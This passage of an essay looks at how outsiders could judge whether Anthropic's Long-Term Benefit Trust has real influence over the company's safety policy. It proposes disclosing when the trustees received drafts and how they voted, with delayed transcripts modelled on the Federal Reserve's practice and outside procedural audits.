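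Trustees who thought that Anthropic was about to cause a catastrophe, and that its executives were ignoring them, would very probably resign and say so. None of those who have left gave that reason, so the trustees have probably either not faced a disagreement that serious or not recognised one.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Outsiders see only finished decisions, so they can't tell whether the trust influenced a decision privately, agreed with it, or was too weak to change it. Access to the drafts and the dates would let them distinguish these cases.

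| What Anthropic could disclose | If the trustees have quiet influence | If they mostly agree | If they are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their view of the first draft | Often critical | Mostly favourable | Critical, or nobody asked |
| What happened to the draft afterwards | It changed | It stayed the same | It stayed the same |
| When they received it | Early enough to change it | At any time | Often after the real decision |
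| Number of outside reviews they requested | Some | Few | Few or none |

The first two rows need to be read together, because an unchanged draft means little unless readers know whether the trustees wanted changes. The last row would help because version 3.4 lets the trustees request private reviews as well as public ones, so they could have requested several without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic could publish the number of requests without revealing anything about its models.

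Ben Bernanke has worked under the disclosure rules of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. When the committee announces a decision, it names the members who voted against it. It publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. The delay in releasing transcripts lets members argue freely in the meeting.

Anthropic could do much the same. When it changes the safety policy, it could publish the date the trustees received the draft and how many supported it. A fuller account of their objections could follow a year or two later, when the commercial secrets were no longer sensitive. The trust would also need the right to publish a short warning immediately, because a year would be too long to wait if a trustee believed a model was too dangerous to release.

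If the published count showed that three of five trustees had opposed a policy change and the board had approved it anyway, investors, reporters and regulators would ask the company why. A board that expected those questions would have more reason to take the trustees' advice, so publishing the count would also strengthen their right to be consulted.

About once a year, Anthropic must already hire an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. That reviewer could confirm whether the board consulted the trustees before each change and whether the briefings took place. The review covers only procedure, so it wouldn't reveal whether anyone listened. But if the trustees had received the February rewrite only a day or two before the board approved it, the reviewer could tell from the dates alone that the consultation was worth little.
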